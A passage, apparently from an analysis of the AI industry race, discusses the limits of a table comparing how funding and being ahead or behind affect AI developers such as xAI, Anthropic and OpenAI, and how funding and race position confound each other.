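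No equally good comparison exists for funding, which would require a developer's source of money to change while its race position stayed the same. xAI merged with SpaceX during a scandal, and Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks. The table also cannot show whether independent labs react more strongly to being behind than Big Tech divisions do, as a higher e would suggest. The only independent lab in the table that was behind is OpenAI in December 2025, which is also the only case with an unclear outcome.

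Comparing only developers in the same race position could understate the effect of funding, even with a much larger table. Developers use money to buy the computing power that puts them ahead, so part of the apparent effect of position may come from funding. Position also affects funding, because a lab that has fallen behind will usually find it harder to raise money.
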